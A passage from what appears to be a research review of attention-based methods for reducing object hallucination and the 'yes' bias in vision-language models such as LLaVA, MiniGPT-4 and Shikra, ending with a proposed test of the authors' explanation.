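| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 10.3 |

Extra image attention helped LLaVA considerably but did little for MiniGPT-4, and with beam search it made Shikra slightly worse. If too little image attention were a general cause of the failures, the gains should have been more consistent. Zohrabi and colleagues add that methods that change a model's internals can make its captions repetitive or unnatural.

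HaloProbe uses attention from individual heads, along with the model's confidence and each object's position and repetition. In tests with LLaVA, an average of 19.4% of captions still mentioned an absent object. Removing the attention from individual heads raised this to 22.0%, while removing position and repetition raised it to 36.1%, so most of the benefit did not depend on detailed attention patterns.

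Training a model to rely more on the image can also increase hallucination. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) put more emphasis during training on words that the image made more likely. The model recognized more objects but also hallucinated more.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested whether models are biased toward answering "yes" because the image receives too little attention. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half the correct answers were "no". In the last eight of its 32 layers, they removed all attention from the system tokens, which come before the image and include the first-token sink. They divided that attention between the image and the user's question in proportion to what each already received.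 On five of six benchmarks, this reduced the bias more than the methods that boosted image attention or suppressed text attention. On one, it more than doubled the share of question pairs with both answers right.

Giving all of the system tokens' attention to the question worked even better, and it also worked better than giving that attention to the image. This is strong evidence against the idea that only the image needs more attention, at least for this bias. It also seems to conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, who found that extra attention to text lowered accuracy. But they changed selected heads throughout most of the model, while Chan and colleagues changed every head in the last quarter.

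Chan and colleagues conclude that excessive attention to system tokens leaves too little for the image and the question. Their proportional method, however, does not change the balance between image and question. If the system tokens receive 70% of the attention, redistributing it multiplies all other weights by about 3.3. When the system tokens have very short value vectors, the head's output is nearly the same mixture of information at about 3.3 times the length. Removing attention to the system tokens without redistributing it would then leave the output almost unchanged, and that version did bring almost no improvement.

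The late heads may therefore have been attending to useful tokens but adding too little to the residual stream. Researchers could test this by multiplying the heads' outputs by the same factor while leaving the attention weights unchanged. If this reduced the bias as much, the cause would be the heads' low output rather than how they divided their attention between the image and the question.
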